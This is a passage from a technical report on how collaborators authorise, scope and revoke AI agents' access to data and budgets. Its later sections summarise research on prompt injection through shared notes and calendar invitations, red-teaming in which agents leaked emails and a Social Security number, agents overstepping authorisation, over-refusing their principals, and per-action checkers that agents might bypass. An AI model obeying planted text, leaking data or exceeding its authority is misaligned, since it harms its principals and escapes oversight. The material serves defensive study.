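Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, built a system in which users decide whose agents may contact theirs. Everyone registers with a central service called the Provider, which verifies users through an outside identity service. Alice registers her agent there with a contact policy. For the joint study, it might contain two rules:

```
bob@bob-uni.example:study_agent    15
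*@bob-uni.example:*                 2
```

Each number limits how many one-time keys an agent can get. The most specific matching rule applies, so Bob's study agent can get 15 keys and any other agent from his university can get 2. An agent that matches no rule gets none. When Bob's agent wants to contact Alice's, the system works as follows.

1. Bob's agent asks the Provider how to reach Alice's agent.
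2. The Provider checks Alice's policy and the remaining budget. It then sends the address and one of the one-time keys that Alice has deposited.
3. The two agents check each other's certificates. They then use the one-time key and a long-term key belonging to Bob's agent to compute a shared secret.
4. Alice's agent encrypts an access token with this secret and sends it to Bob's agent.
5. Bob's agent attaches the token to each request. Alice's agent checks that it issued the token to this agent, and that the token has not expired or reached its limit on requests.

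The agents only go back to the Provider when a token runs out, so the extra time is:

(round trip to the Provider + cryptographic work) × number of tokens

The number of tokens is the number of requests divided by the limit per token, rounded up. With a limit of 10, an agent needs 10 tokens for 100 requests. A higher limit saves time but lets a compromised agent do more before anyone stops it.

Syros and colleagues tested the system on three tasks: scheduling a meeting, preparing an expense report and writing a blog post. They put the extra time at 0.165 seconds per task for agents in Asia and Europe and a Provider on the US west coast. This was less than 0.6 per cent of the time taken by the quickest task, the expense report, which took about 28 seconds. The system blocked seven of the eight kinds of attack they tested, including stolen tokens and attempts to impersonate another agent. In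 the eighth, a malicious agent with a valid token could send requests until the token ran out.

Speed is therefore not much of an obstacle to checking agents this way. The larger limitation for Alice is that her policy controls only who may make contact. Zhou and Zhang distinguish this from authorising the requests that follow. Syros and colleagues say that a token applies to a specific task, but its five fields are a random number, the times of issue and expiry, the limit on requests, and the key of Bob's agent. The token has no field for the dataset or the 2,000 euros, so Alice's agent would still need something like her signed grant to decide how to answer.

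The control is also one-sided, because only the receiving agent's user sets a policy. If Alice's agent starts a conversation with Bob's, the Provider checks only Bob's policy, although Alice's agent might give away data too.

Alice and Bob would have to use the same Provider, since Syros and colleagues have not designed a way for several Providers to work together. They would also have to trust it. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) shows that a compromised Provider could register users without checking them or let forbidden agents through. Having several machines agree on every decision gave the strongest protection, but the system could then handle only about 1 per cent of the usual number of common requests. It could handle about 95 per cent when the Provider was monitored and about 85 per cent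 when users' agents audited it.

### Justifying each action

*JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) addresses what agents may do after they have made contact. Its framework is for organisations that share data under many policies, where no participant knows all of them. Some policies are confidential. For example, if a company must show Pam's consent before processing a file called cancer_patient_55.csv, anyone who sees that requirement could infer that Pam has cancer.

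The framework has two kinds of message. A statement expresses one party's own policy, and that party can send it only to those who need it. An agreement is common to everyone, and Esterhuyse and colleagues expect a committee to write it in advance and change it rarely. Before an agent acts, it collects enough messages to justify the action. The action is permitted if it meets three conditions:

- It is *valid*, meaning that the collected messages, taken together as rules, do not produce an error.
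- It is *sourced*, meaning that the author of each message really did state it.
- It is *based* on an agreement that is currently in force.

Suppose the agreement for the joint study makes it an error to read the dataset without Alice's consent, and Alice has stated that Bob's agent may read it until 31 March. Bob's agent presents both the agreement and Alice's statement with its request. If it leaves out Alice's statement, the rules produce an error. The action has no basis if the agent leaves out the agreement, and it is not sourced if the agent invents a statement by Alice.

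Bob's agent must find a justification, and whoever checks it only has to look at what the agent presents. The rules always give the same result for the same messages, so two auditors who see the same justification will agree on whether it is valid, even if neither knows every policy. Esterhuyse and colleagues also gave a computer-checked proof that later messages cannot overturn a finding that an action was permitted at the time. They tried out the framework by reproducing the usage scenarios of Brane, an existing system for processing medical data.

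JustAct suggests a sensible way to combine the constructions above. Alice and Bob could sign a short joint agreement containing the rules that rarely change, such as whose consent is required for each resource. Each could then issue and replace their own grants without the other having to sign again. Both would need software that uses the same policy language, which is a bigger commitment than agreeing on a hash.

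### Promises about the other side

Alice's data store can block a download, but only Bob's own systems can control what his agent does with the results it takes away. Alice's agent could therefore ask for a promise before it hands over any authority.

1. Bob's agent signs a promise to refuse any booking that would take total spending above the limit it receives. The promise lists the figures it needs for this, such as the limit, the price and the amount already spent.
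2. Alice's agent compares the promise with its own record of how Bob's agent has kept earlier ones.
3. If the record is good enough, Alice's agent issues a credential with the limit in it, within terms that Alice has approved.
4. When Bob's agent makes a booking, Bob's software checks it against the limit.
5. Alice's agent looks at the receipts from the facility and updates its record.

The promise is useful even if Alice trusts Bob completely, because it shows her which limits his software can apply. A limit that his software ignores has no effect on his side. But a promise doesn't enforce anything by itself, and a record of past promises can miss violations that Alice's agent can't observe. Overspending by Bob's agent will leave a receipt, but if his agent shows the data to Carol's agent, Alice's agent may never detect it and would then record the promise as kept.

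In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) offer a way to decide which tasks need more than a signed limit. They define delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and intent and a way to establish trust. They classify tasks by several properties, including how easy the outcome is to verify and whether it is reversible. If the outcome is easy to verify, as with a mathematical proof, the delegator doesn't need to trust the delegate. Open-ended research needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive supervision.

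By this standard, the microscope booking is an easy case because it comes with a receipt and possibly a refund. The dataset is much harder because nobody can take back a disclosure or easily prove that no copies remain. Alice can rely mostly on signed limits for the money, but for the data she also has to rely on her judgement of Bob.

Tomašev and colleagues also worry about what they call a zone of indifference, a range of instructions that an agent carries out without question. In a chain of agents, each can pass on a slightly misunderstood request because no rule forbids it. They want agents to stop and ask when a request is allowed but ambiguous. For example, Bob's agent should ask for clarification if Carol's agent tells it to fetch "the study data".

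They mention that delegation can be mutual, as it is between Alice and Bob, but treat this as an exception to the usual one-way request. *AIP* (2026) credits them with proposing a macaroon-based token for delegated authority, but notes that they supplied no protocol or implementation.

### What a signed agent card asserts

Agents that use A2A find each other through agent cards. A card describes the agent that receives requests, listing its name, provider, address, skills and the ways to sign in. When Bob's agent asks for the dataset, it reads the card of Alice's agent, and Alice's agent learns about Bob's agent from whatever credentials come with the request.

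The A2A specification makes signing the card optional. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card and that it comes from the provider it names, as long as the verifier has the right key. The signature can include a web address for fetching the key, but an impostor could include one too, so the verifier needs its own list of trusted keys.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that requests go to the attacker. Checking the signature against a trusted key prevents this. But Ghumare points out that a signature protects the card's integrity without establishing identity, and users still have to decide whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

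The specification's sample card lists a company as the provider and has no field for the person the agent acts for, so the card for Bob's agent would probably name the business that hosts it. The skills on a card consist of names, tags and examples. Ghumare notes that A2A gives them no defined meaning, so listing "academic research" doesn't determine which files an agent may read.

A2A leaves each service to decide how it authorises requests, but it does provide a useful way to pause a task. If Bob's agent asks for a second dataset, Alice's agent can mark the task as waiting for authorisation and ask Alice. According to Ghumare, this status does not itself authorise anything, and an approval obtained during one pause must not automatically cover later messages. Alice's agent could usefully check her signed grant before deciding whether to pause.

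### Accepting an issuer from another organisation

Alice's key may be new to the microscope facility. In *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026) propose that each organisation choose its own trust anchors and run a gateway, software that checks agents' requests to and from other organisations. Bob's agent would give the gateway a token from his university and describe the action it is requesting. The gateway would exchange the token for one with narrower permissions that works at the facility. The organisations must already have agreed to accept each other's tokens.

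King and colleagues recommend separate identity systems with explicit agreements between them. They don't expect a single system for everyone to solve the problem, because somebody would have to govern all the names and distribute the trust anchors, and it would have to work in very different settings.

If forty organisations make these agreements in pairs, they need 780. A trust registry reduces the work by publishing a list of issuers that its members can accept for particular purposes. The facility could look up Alice's university in the registry, see that it is listed as a source of staff keys, and accept her key. Members of a federation also agree on common rules, such as how carefully to check people's identities.

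These remedies require somebody to check applicants, remove organisations that break the rules, and stop attackers from adding false entries. King and colleagues require registries to authenticate every registration but do not define a format for the registries. A mistake by the registry can affect every member, much as a compromised Provider can in SAGA. Joining may also be too expensive for a small laboratory, and a person without an institution may not be eligible.

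The registry can confirm that the key belongs to Alice, a member of staff, but the facility also needs to know whether she may spend this budget. Blackburn and colleagues propose that each organisation keep a versioned record of what each person and agent may commit, and check it every time someone relies on that authority. The facility could then find out whether Alice may spend the budget, if her university were willing to let outsiders query its staff's spending limits.

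Even if the facility accepts every issuer, its software may not be able to parse the chain. According to *AI Identity* (2026), industry guidelines and NIST's project on agent identity both identify the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to adoption by businesses.

### Agreeing what a scope means

Suppose Alice's data store treats "read" as looking at data inside the store, while the software at Bob's university treats it as permission to keep a local copy. The two systems can then act differently on the same signed grant. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next, so permission to read a document does not include permission to send it to someone else. Alice and Bob would have to write separate terms for reading, copying, sending to another service and showing to another person.

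Organisations that share data already have a policy language, ODRL, that covers some of this. Lee and Lee found that an ODRL policy can name an agent as a party but cannot restrict how that agent delegates to others. The nearest terms in ODRL deal with passing the data itself to third parties, whereas Alice wants to restrict which agents may work on data that stays in her store.

Lee and Lee's experiments also reveal a weakness in using a hash to show that terms match. They made 90 edits to a sample data-sharing agreement and its definitions, and evaluated each on 344,512 requests. Six of the edits kept the agreement's wording and changed only how the system classified a field, for instance as sensitive or not. All six changed what the agreement allowed, but a program that looked for changes in the policy text missed them.

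Alice and Bob might agree that no sensitive data leaves the store. If an administrator later reclassifies the donors' ages as not sensitive, the hash of their terms stays the same even though the ages can now leave. Their terms should therefore also contain a hash of the definitions they depend on. Lee and Lee would treat the reclassification as a policy change that a person has to review, but they have not yet built the registry this needs.

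Some obligations also need software on the other side to carry them out. In another experiment by Lee and Lee, a model received instructions in its prompt to protect certain fields, but those fields still reached the model in all 105 cases. When ordinary software applied the rule to the model's tool calls, the fields reached the model in none. But the software protected only the fields the rule named, and sensitive values elsewhere got through in all seven tests. If a donor's name appears in a free-text comment, for example, a rule about the "name" column won't protect it.

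### Showing only part of the terms

The facility needs to see that Alice allows microscope bookings up to 2,000 euros, but not the dataset terms or Bob's availability. If Alice and Bob signed a plain joint agreement, Bob's agent would have to show the facility all of it, because the signatures cover the whole text.

Selective disclosure can keep the other terms private. Alice's software hashes each term with its own random value, then signs the list of hashes. Bob's agent shows the facility the signed list, but reveals the text and random value of only the booking term. The facility checks that the text and random value together produce one of the signed hashes. The IETF draft *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) applies this technique to agent cards.

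Hiding terms is risky if one limits another. If "up to 2,000 euros" and "until 31 March" were separate terms, Bob's agent could show the amount in April and leave out the date. Alice should keep each permission and all its limits in a single term, or mark the terms that the holder must always reveal. The example record above lists the dates separately from the permissions, so it would have to change.

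People's identities are harder to hide than the terms they agree to, because the facility will want to know who was responsible if equipment gets damaged. In JustAct, statements can be shared only with the parties who need them, but anyone who has to check a justification must see every message in it.

### Terms that nobody has defined

Alice and Bob can state most of their arrangement with existing tools, though sometimes awkwardly. But they will probably need four terms that no specification appears to define in a way their agents could test.

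| Term | A question Alice and Bob might face | Closest thing available |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Does a separate paper about the method count as part of the joint study? | A text field for a goal |
| Reciprocity | May Alice's agent withhold the data if Bob's results are late? | A condition that Bob has signed a matching grant |
| Confidentiality between the agents | May Bob's agent remember what it learned about Alice's plans after the study ends? | Encryption against outsiders |
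| Disagreement | Who decides if Alice wants to publish the data and Bob doesn't? | A required number of approvals |

The "requires" field in the example record is a weak form of reciprocity. A program can check that Bob signed a promise to share his results, but not that the results he shared were complete. Alice and Bob could add a deadline and name the files he must deliver. They would then have to decide whether a late file suspends everything or only the permission for the dataset, and whether Alice's agent may make that decision alone.

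Confidentiality is a problem because the agents have to talk to cooperate. While arranging a meeting, Alice's agent might mention that she has a job interview on Thursday. Encryption keeps this from eavesdroppers but not from Bob's agent, which may send it to the company that runs its model. A rule about access to files doesn't cover what an agent learns in conversation. Alice and Bob could agree on how long their agents keep such information and who else may receive it, though neither could easily check that the other complied.

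A required number of approvals determines when a decision is valid, but it doesn't resolve a disagreement between two people. If Alice and Bob must both approve publication, either can block it. If only one must approve, Alice can publish while Bob is still objecting. They could name a third person to decide, perhaps the head of the project, and include that person's key in the agreement. Otherwise, their agents should leave the data unpublished and let Alice and Bob talk.

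## Withdrawing a grant

Alice's trust in Bob could fade over months of late replies, or end as soon as she learns that he sent her data to a competitor. Her grant either works or doesn't, because the microscope facility can only accept or refuse a booking. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a format for publishing the status of credentials. Each credential has exactly one status at a time, and the basic ones are valid, invalid and temporarily suspended.

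Alice can imitate a gradual loss of trust by replacing her grant with a narrower one, say for 500 euros instead of 2,000. She could also sign grants that last a week and renew them by hand, so that her permission lapses when she no longer wants to renew it. If her software renews them automatically, they continue even if she no longer trusts Bob.

### How a verifier learns that a grant has ended

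Alice's signature still passes the check after she changes her mind, so the verifier needs newer information than the grant itself contains.

Short token lifetimes require the least work from the verifier. Alice's data store could accept access tokens that last an hour, and Bob's agent would use a longer-lived refresh token to get a new one when each expires. When Alice withdraws the grant, the authorisation server refuses the next renewal. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) warns that the current access token may keep working until it expires, because a store that checks tokens by itself is not notified of the withdrawal.

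With a status list, the issuer assigns each credential a position in a row of bits and changes the bit at that position when it withdraws the credential. The issuer signs and publishes the list. The facility downloads the whole list and checks the position named in the credential.

The verifier can also ask the issuer whether a particular token is active. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a procedure for this. The issuer's server must authenticate every service that asks, so the microscope facility would first need an arrangement with Alice's university.

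Finally, the issuer can push a message to services when something changes, for example through the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework. IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), an individual draft, defines a command that makes a server revoke all of a user's refresh tokens. The server should also revoke the user's access tokens where feasible. The command names a user and not a particular grant, so it is better suited to dealing with a stolen account than to withdrawing one collaborator's access.

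### How long Bob's agent could keep acting

Suppose Bob's agent gets a one-hour token at 10:00 and Alice withdraws her grant a second later. If the data store never checks the status, the agent can keep reading until the token expires at 11:00.

Now suppose the store checked the status at 10:00 and keeps the answer for five minutes. It next asks at 10:05, so the agent has at most five minutes. Richer forbids keeping an answer beyond the token's own expiry, which can only shorten this. In general:

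longest exposure = the shorter of (time left on the token) and (delay in publishing the withdrawal + time the verifier keeps the answer)

The publishing delay adds to the exposure. If the issuer publishes a new status list every five minutes, the store might download the old list just before the new one appears and keep it for another five. The exposure is then almost ten minutes. Looker and colleagues recommend counting the five minutes from the download, because this spreads the load on the server, but for critical uses they let the verifier count from publication. This reduces the exposure to about five minutes.

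*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests budgeting for the number of operations as well as the time, by multiplying the exposure time by the agent's request rate. At two requests a minute, Bob's agent could make 120 requests in the hour and 10 in five minutes. The 2,000-euro ceiling limits the damage for the microscope in both cases. With the dataset, though, one request may be enough to do the damage if the store allows downloads.

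All of this assumes that the server refuses to renew the token. On the IETF's OAuth mailing list, Chiradeep (2026) pointed out that an agent could keep renewing its token after the withdrawal if the server doesn't check the delegation again, and wanted the specification to recommend that check. Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services replied that issuing refresh tokens in such cases is a risk decision for each server. He quoted the token exchange standard, which allows them when a program needs access after the original credential has ended, for example because the user is offline. This is reasonable for an overnight job, but Alice would want to know that the agent could keep its access after she withdraws the grant.

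### What each check costs

| Mechanism | Longest exposure in the example | What happens in an outage | What the issuer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, no status check | 60 minutes | Work stops at the next renewal | That the agent is still active each hour |
| Status list, kept for five minutes | 5 to 10 minutes | The verifier can use its copy until the list expires | Which service downloaded the list, but not for which credential |
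| Query, answer kept for five minutes | 5 minutes | Work stops within five minutes, if the store refuses when it gets no answer | Roughly when and where the agent uses the token |
| Query for every request | Almost none | Work stops at once, on the same condition | Every use |
| Pushed message | The delivery time | A lost message may leave the token working until it expires | Little about use, but it must know whom to notify |

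Shorter token lifetimes reduce the first figure but give the issuer more work. Blackburn and colleagues propose using a saved status for low-risk payments and a live query for high-risk ones. Alice could likewise allow a saved status for the calendar and require a live query before every charge to her budget.

The privacy of a status list depends on how many credentials share it. Looker and colleagues warn that an issuer can track a credential by giving it its own list or web address. The illustrative grant in section 7 makes this mistake, since its status address ends in "study-1". Alice's university would see each time the facility checked on Bob. The university could fix this by putting the grant in a list with thousands of others.

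### Ending what Bob passed on

Suppose Alice had let Bob pass on access to the dataset, and he had given Carol some of that access. If Alice ends her grant to Bob, Carol's access should end too, because it depends on his. With a chain of signed capabilities, this happens if the data store checks the status of every link.

Tokens are harder to withdraw. Carol's agent may hold a separate token from a different server, and Chiradeep notes that such tokens stay valid until they expire, even if Alice has withdrawn her consent further up the chain. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave it largely to each server's policy whether revoking one token also revokes related ones. The store could check the entire chain on every request, but then a single unreachable server could stop Carol's work.

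The store also has to keep a record of revoked grants. Bucci and colleagues recommend giving every delegation an expiry date, partly so that a service can delete its record of a revoked grant once the grant would have expired anyway.

### When Carol has a second path

Carol may also have access from someone else. Say the university's data manager approved her separately for the same dataset:

```
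university -> Alice -> Bob -> Carol -> Carol's agent
                       Bob -> Bob's agent
university -> data manager -> Carol
```

Liu and colleagues treat such grants as a graph, with people and agents as nodes and each grant as an edge. In their rule, a party keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path of valid grants leads to it from a trust anchor, here the university. If G is the graph and e the grant that ends, the parties who lose access are:

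reach(G) − reach(G without e)

Here "reach" means everyone with such a path, so the rule removes those who had one before and have none afterwards.

| Grant that ends | Who loses access |
|---|---|
| Alice to Bob | Bob and his agent |
| Data manager to Carol | Nobody, because Carol still has Bob's path |
| Both together | Bob, Carol and both their agents |

A simpler program would cut off everyone below Bob, including Carol, although the data manager's approval still stands. A program that has access to only one organisation's records can cut off too few. If Carol had no second path and her agent ran at another university, the program might fail to cut off that agent.

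Programmers can easily get the last row of the table wrong. Software that works out the effect of each withdrawal separately and adds up the results removes only Bob and his agent. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on about 40,000 sets of simultaneous withdrawals in random graphs, and it missed somebody in roughly 21 per cent of them.

They also recorded 500 runs of agent workflows built with LangGraph, a common framework for connecting agents. In 320 withdrawals where an agent had another source of authority, their rule kept the agent's access every time and the simpler program removed it every time. This result follows from how the rule and the program are defined, so the test mainly shows that real software can produce the records the rule needs. The workflows were controlled examples, and Liu and colleagues leave open how news of a withdrawal reaches everyone.

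Keeping Carol's access is wrong in several situations. If the dataset needs approval from both Alice and the data manager, one surviving path isn't enough, and Liu and colleagues say that their rule doesn't cover such approvals. If someone has stolen Carol's key, the store should reject the key whichever path it uses. The data manager may also have approved Carol only because Bob was vouching for her. The graph shows two independent paths, but the reason for the manager's approval is gone, and a program can't detect that unless the manager recorded Bob's vouching as a condition.

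Whether Alice should do anything about Carol's other access also depends on why she is ending her grant to Bob. If the study's budget ran out, that access is not her concern. If she has learned that Carol leaked data, she needs to contact the data manager, because Carol will still have access after the grant to Bob ends.

### Permission, relationship and data

Alice can withdraw permission, for instance because the study is over, without taking back anything she has said about Bob. She can also retract her relationship credential but leave the dataset grant in place because the funder requires it. The current draft needs a credential from each side, so either person could presumably end a verifiable relationship by withdrawing theirs. Doing so may also end other access. For example, if Alice's agent shows her free time to anyone with a current relationship credential, Bob can no longer see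 it.

Retracting an endorsement doesn't make it false. If Bob returned Alice's last dataset on time, her signed statement saying so remains true whatever happens later. She can stop vouching for his judgement, but a verifier that saved the old endorsement may still count it.

Neither kind of withdrawal can take back data. Zhou and Zhang say that revocation can block future reads, but that a recipient keeps whatever has already arrived. The workflow's stored copies need their own controls on use and release. Alice could ask Bob to sign a statement that he has deleted his copies, which would at least help in a dispute. The "no download" term at the start protects her much more than any later revocation.

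### Work in progress and promises to others

Suppose Bob's agent sends the facility a 600-euro booking, the connection drops, and Alice withdraws her grant before any reply arrives. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking a grant blocks a second attempt but doesn't establish whether the first succeeded. Alice's software should keep the 600 euros reserved until the facility confirms the outcome, so that no other agent can spend it.

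The booking may also be halfway through the facility's own systems. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2025) describes tokens designed to preserve the user's authorisation through a chain of internal requests. This keeps the steps consistent, but it could also let a booking go through after Alice withdraws the grant, unless some step checks the grant again. The natural place for that check is just before the charge.

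Lodderstedt and colleagues expect programs to cope with losing a token at any moment. A program can recover from this more easily than a half-finished experiment can. Alice could prepare for it with a small second grant that takes effect when the main one ends. This grant would let Bob's agent save results and cancel bookings, but not read new data or spend money. If she suspects theft, she should withhold the second grant too.

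A completed booking is a promise to the facility, which may have reserved a technician and turned other users away because the grant was valid at the time. Alice can ask for a refund, but it seems unfair to cancel the charge just because her grant has since ended. In law, Bob's authority may even last until the facility has notice that the grant has ended (see section 10). The facility would want proof that the grant was valid when it accepted the booking. Looker and colleagues define an optional way to request an old status list, but they advise issuers not to offer it without strong reasons, because it exposes information about people's past. As long as a dispute is possible, the facility could instead keep the signed list it used.

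### Ending a joint grant

When Alice and Bob make matching grants, each can withdraw their own. The example in section 7 makes Alice's grant depend on one from Bob, but leaves open whether hers ends when his does. If hers ends too, Bob can shut down the whole arrangement by hiding his calendar. If hers continues, he can read all of Alice's data and then withdraw her access to the results. Alice and Bob could instead link the dataset only to the results, and agree that results from data already used stay available to both for 30 days.

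Either person in a joint agreement should be able to stop access alone. If ending access required both signatures, Bob could keep reading Alice's data against her will. Publishing the finished analysis should still require both approvals after the agreement ends, because nobody can undo publication.

Bob should also hear about a withdrawal. Otherwise his agent may keep retrying, or promise a colleague results that it can no longer get. The agent can't tell a withdrawal from an ordinary expiry by checking the token's status, because Richer advises servers not to disclose why a token is inactive. But if Alice has to give notice first, a dishonest agent can use the time to copy everything. It makes more sense to end access and notify Bob at the same time, and to keep notice periods for things like shared bookings, where a few more days of access do little harm.

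Other people may also learn of the withdrawal. A verifier can save the position of Bob's credential and check it every day. Looker and colleagues give the example of an employer's credential, which someone could watch for a suspension without the employee knowing. They warn that any status beyond valid and invalid is likely to reveal private information, and that revoking a batch of credentials together can show that they belong together. If Alice revokes her grant, her endorsement and her relationship credential on the same afternoon, a watcher could reasonably guess that she and Bob have quarrelled.

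That can do real harm, especially to the junior person of the two, and the guess may be wrong, because replacing a lost key can look the same. The harm is a reason to reveal little, through frequent reissue, large shared lists and no public reasons, but not a good reason to leave a dataset open to someone Alice no longer trusts. If nothing is urgent, Alice can let a credential expire, which looks the same whether the study has finished or the friendship has ended.

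Specifications cover how to check status better than they cover the terms on which parties separate, so Alice and Bob would have to address the last three rows of this table in their own agreement.

| Question | What exists | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How does a verifier check a status? | Richer's published standard, and the Token Status List, which is awaiting publication | How long to keep an answer |
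| Does ending one token end others? | Lodderstedt and colleagues' published standard | Mostly each server's policy |
| Does Carol keep a second path? | Liu and colleagues' research proposal | Grants that need several approvals |
| What happens to work in progress? | Parts, such as cancelling a request where a service allows it | A common rule across services |
| Can one person end a joint grant? | Apparently nothing | Everything, including what ends with it |
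| Must the other person hear of it? | Apparently nothing for two people | When to tell them, and how much |

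## What a valid credential does not show about the agent's conduct

Suppose Alice's grant is still in force and Bob's agent books a 600-euro session on the microscope. The facility can check that Alice permits bookings of this kind, but not that this one helps the study, which is what she wanted when she signed.

Surapani and colleagues argue that a signature can reliably prove that the holder of a private key signed the grant. Proving that this person understood and intended a particular later action is an unsolved problem, because a language model chooses the steps in between and its reasoning leaves no cryptographic record. They think more cryptography cannot solve this problem, and suggest asking a person before important actions or proving formally that an action falls within the original instruction. A formal proof would be hard for an instruction as loose as "help with the study".

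### How a permitted action can be wrong

An agent can misread its task. Bob asks for a microscope session for the new samples, and his agent books Tuesday although the samples arrive on Thursday. The price, date and instrument all fit Alice's grant, so she pays for a session with no samples to examine.

Text from outside can also redirect an agent, because a language model receives instructions and information in the same stream. Suppose a stranger leaves a comment in the study's shared notes telling agents to reserve a full day, and Bob's agent makes the reservation. The facility still receives a genuine signature from the right key. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorisation, because the stranger has no authority over Alice's budget but uses the agent's, as in the confused deputy problem. On their account, the possible damage depends on what the agent is allowed to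 do at that moment, not on how sophisticated the text is.

Finally, an agent can take several permitted steps that together produce a result nobody permitted. The dataset lists donors by age and date of visit, without names. The study's calendar lists the donors' names next to their appointments. Bob's agent is allowed to read both, and can identify the donors by matching the dates. Databases have long had a similar problem, since a series of harmless queries can reveal a protected fact. Surapani and colleagues warn that the usual remedies for databases don't carry over directly to agents, which combine many kinds of source in ordinary language.

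### Why trusting Bob is not enough

Alice trusts Bob because she has seen how he handles data and he would lose a lot by letting her down. His agent has no history with her and nothing to lose. It may also run on a different model next month, follow instructions from people other than Bob, or reveal things he would have kept to himself.

In the two-week study behind *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers tried to make six agents fail. The agents had email accounts, chat channels and wide control over their own machines. They did most of what strangers asked, unless it looked plainly harmful. One gave a list of 124 emails to someone who was not its owner, then the text of nine unrelated to that person. Another refused to extract a Social Security number from an email but disclosed it when asked for the whole message.

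The agents also refused many improper requests. One rejected more than 14 variations of messages with fake administrator labels, and another refused to forge a sender's address. Two agents with the same owner and the same model received the same request from an outsider to move a file, and only one complied. The study looked for single examples of failure, so it doesn't report failure rates. It attributes the failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom an agent serves, whom it is merely talking to, and what it owes to each. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful.

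*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) measured this kind of confusion in 13 models. Each model acted as an agent for one person and talked to another whose interests may conflict. For example, the agent might have to sell a used car without revealing the owner's lowest price. An agent fails if it reveals such a secret, gives in to pressure, or refuses a reasonable request from the person it represents. Li and Shi ran 36 situations under three sets of instructions, five times each.

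Nine models failed in at most 19.5 per cent of conversations, and three failed in at least 53.6 per cent. The three worst rarely leaked anything. They mostly refused their own principal's requests. In 24 new situations, the better group leaked secrets in 18 per cent of conversations. The two remedies that Li and Shi developed only traded one kind of failure for the other. (Li works for Pine AI, whose agents handle phone disputes for customers, so the company has an interest in the subject.)

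Agents also exceed their instructions when no one is attacking them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of this. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's code there from the user's account. Such actions were technically possible in the test but never necessary to finish the task. Four models attempted every task in three agent programs and at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs.

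| Runs compared | Share in which the agent overstepped |
|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Malicious text or ordinary pressure, in 87 matched pairs of tasks | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Overstepping would or would not cause direct harm, in 91 matched pairs | 17.9% or 20.8% (no significant difference) |
| The agent did or did not consult the user before finishing | 14.0% or 21.6% |

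Agents overstepped in 19.1 per cent of the runs in which they completed the task, so Alice can't infer much about her agent's conduct from a booking that went through. Most surprisingly, ordinary pressure, which could reach the agent through files, old notes or other people's messages, led agents to overstep more often than malicious text did.

The overall rate probably overstates the problem in everyday work, because every task derives from a known failure. But the test misses any overstepping that Zhang and colleagues did not specify in advance. The last row shows only an association, and agents may have asked in cases where the boundary was easier to notice. It still somewhat supports telling an agent to ask when in doubt, as long as the questions are rare enough for people to read them.

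### What someone would have to attest about the agent

Attestation is signed evidence about software, such as which program is running and on which machine. The identity systems in section 4 can collect it before they issue a credential. According to Surapani and colleagues, organisations already use this, but the evidence comes from within single organisations, and attesting an agent outside controlled infrastructure is still an open problem. An agent on Bob's own laptop would be one example.

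They would also register facts that matter particularly for agents, including which model an agent uses, who controls its standing instructions, what it stores in memory and whether it may create other agents, but Alice would want to know more than this.

| What Alice would want to know | What attestation or a signed record could offer | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which program is running | Evidence from the platform that runs it | Agents on machines that no such platform controls |
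| Which model it uses | A statement from the company that operates the agent | Whether the model behaves as it did before the last update |
| Whose instructions it follows | The registered owner, and who may change its settings | Whether it will also obey a stranger's comment |
| What it can reach | A list of its tools and data sources | Tools that somebody adds later |
| Whether it keeps secrets | Signed test results | What it will reveal in a new conversation |

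The name of the model is not enough to predict how an agent will behave. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14 per cent of runs in two of the three programs that Zhang and colleagues tested, and in 18.9 per cent in the third. In Li and Shi's tests, Qwen3-32B was in the better group, while Qwen3.5-27B, from a later release, was one of the three models that refused too much. If Bob accepts an update, his agent could behave rather differently while keeping the same key and the same delegation from him.

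An attestation can also go out of date while the agent is working. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could rewrite their own instruction files. Surapani and colleagues list a change of model or prompt as a reason to revoke an agent's credentials, and they want new approval when it gains a tool. Otherwise, an agent Bob set up to read calendars could later gain access to his email without any change to its program.

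Signed test results could come closest to describing conduct. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) takes five duties that human agents owe their principals, such as confidentiality and staying within their authority, and turns them into events that software can detect in a log. A tester could sign the results for one combination of model and program. Alice would then know how often that combination failed in tests, which would help her decide what to give it access to.

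### Checking each action where it takes effect

Since nobody can vouch for what an agent will do next, Surapani and colleagues want a separate program to examine each action the model proposes, just before it would take effect, and allow or refuse it.

In their example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant proposes to look up the salary and email it, but the checker refuses both actions because the task only allowed reading the calendar. The checker doesn't have to recognise the invitation as malicious, which is a great advantage over filters that try to spot bad text. A filter that misses a few per cent of attacks may be good enough for a chatbot, but not for an agent that can make payments, because an attacker can keep trying until one goes through.

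A checker close to the model has access to the task and the text that prompted an action, but the agent may be able to bypass it. A checker close to the resource is hard to bypass but may receive only a valid token. One at the email service, for instance, might have to either block all outside mail or let this message through. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several checkers at different points.

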